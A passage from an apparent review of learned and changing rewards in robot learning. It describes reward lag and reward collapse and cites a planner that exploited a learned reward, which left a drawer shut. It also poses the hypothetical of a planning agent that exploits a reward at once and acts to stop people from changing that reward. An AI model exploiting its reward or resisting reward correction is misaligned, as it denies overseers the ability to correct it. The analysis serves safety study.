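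A changing reward also causes problems. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), the faster the reward changed, the further the policy lagged behind the best available plan. The reward could also collapse, meaning it no longer distinguished demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour and gave the robot nothing to learn from.

The more serious objection is that an update corrects an exploit only after the agent has tried it. An agent that learns by trial and error usually approaches an exploit gradually, which gives people a chance to notice, but an agent that can plan may carry out a harmful exploit the first time it thinks of one. It might also foresee that people will change its reward and try to stop them, because it judges the change by its current reward.

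None of the cases in the table shows an agent resisting an update. Bakshi and Bose's planner does illustrate the first part of the objection, though, because it exploited the learned reward without ever training on it. The only consequence was that a drawer stayed shut, so there was time to correct the reward. Of the fixes Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most.
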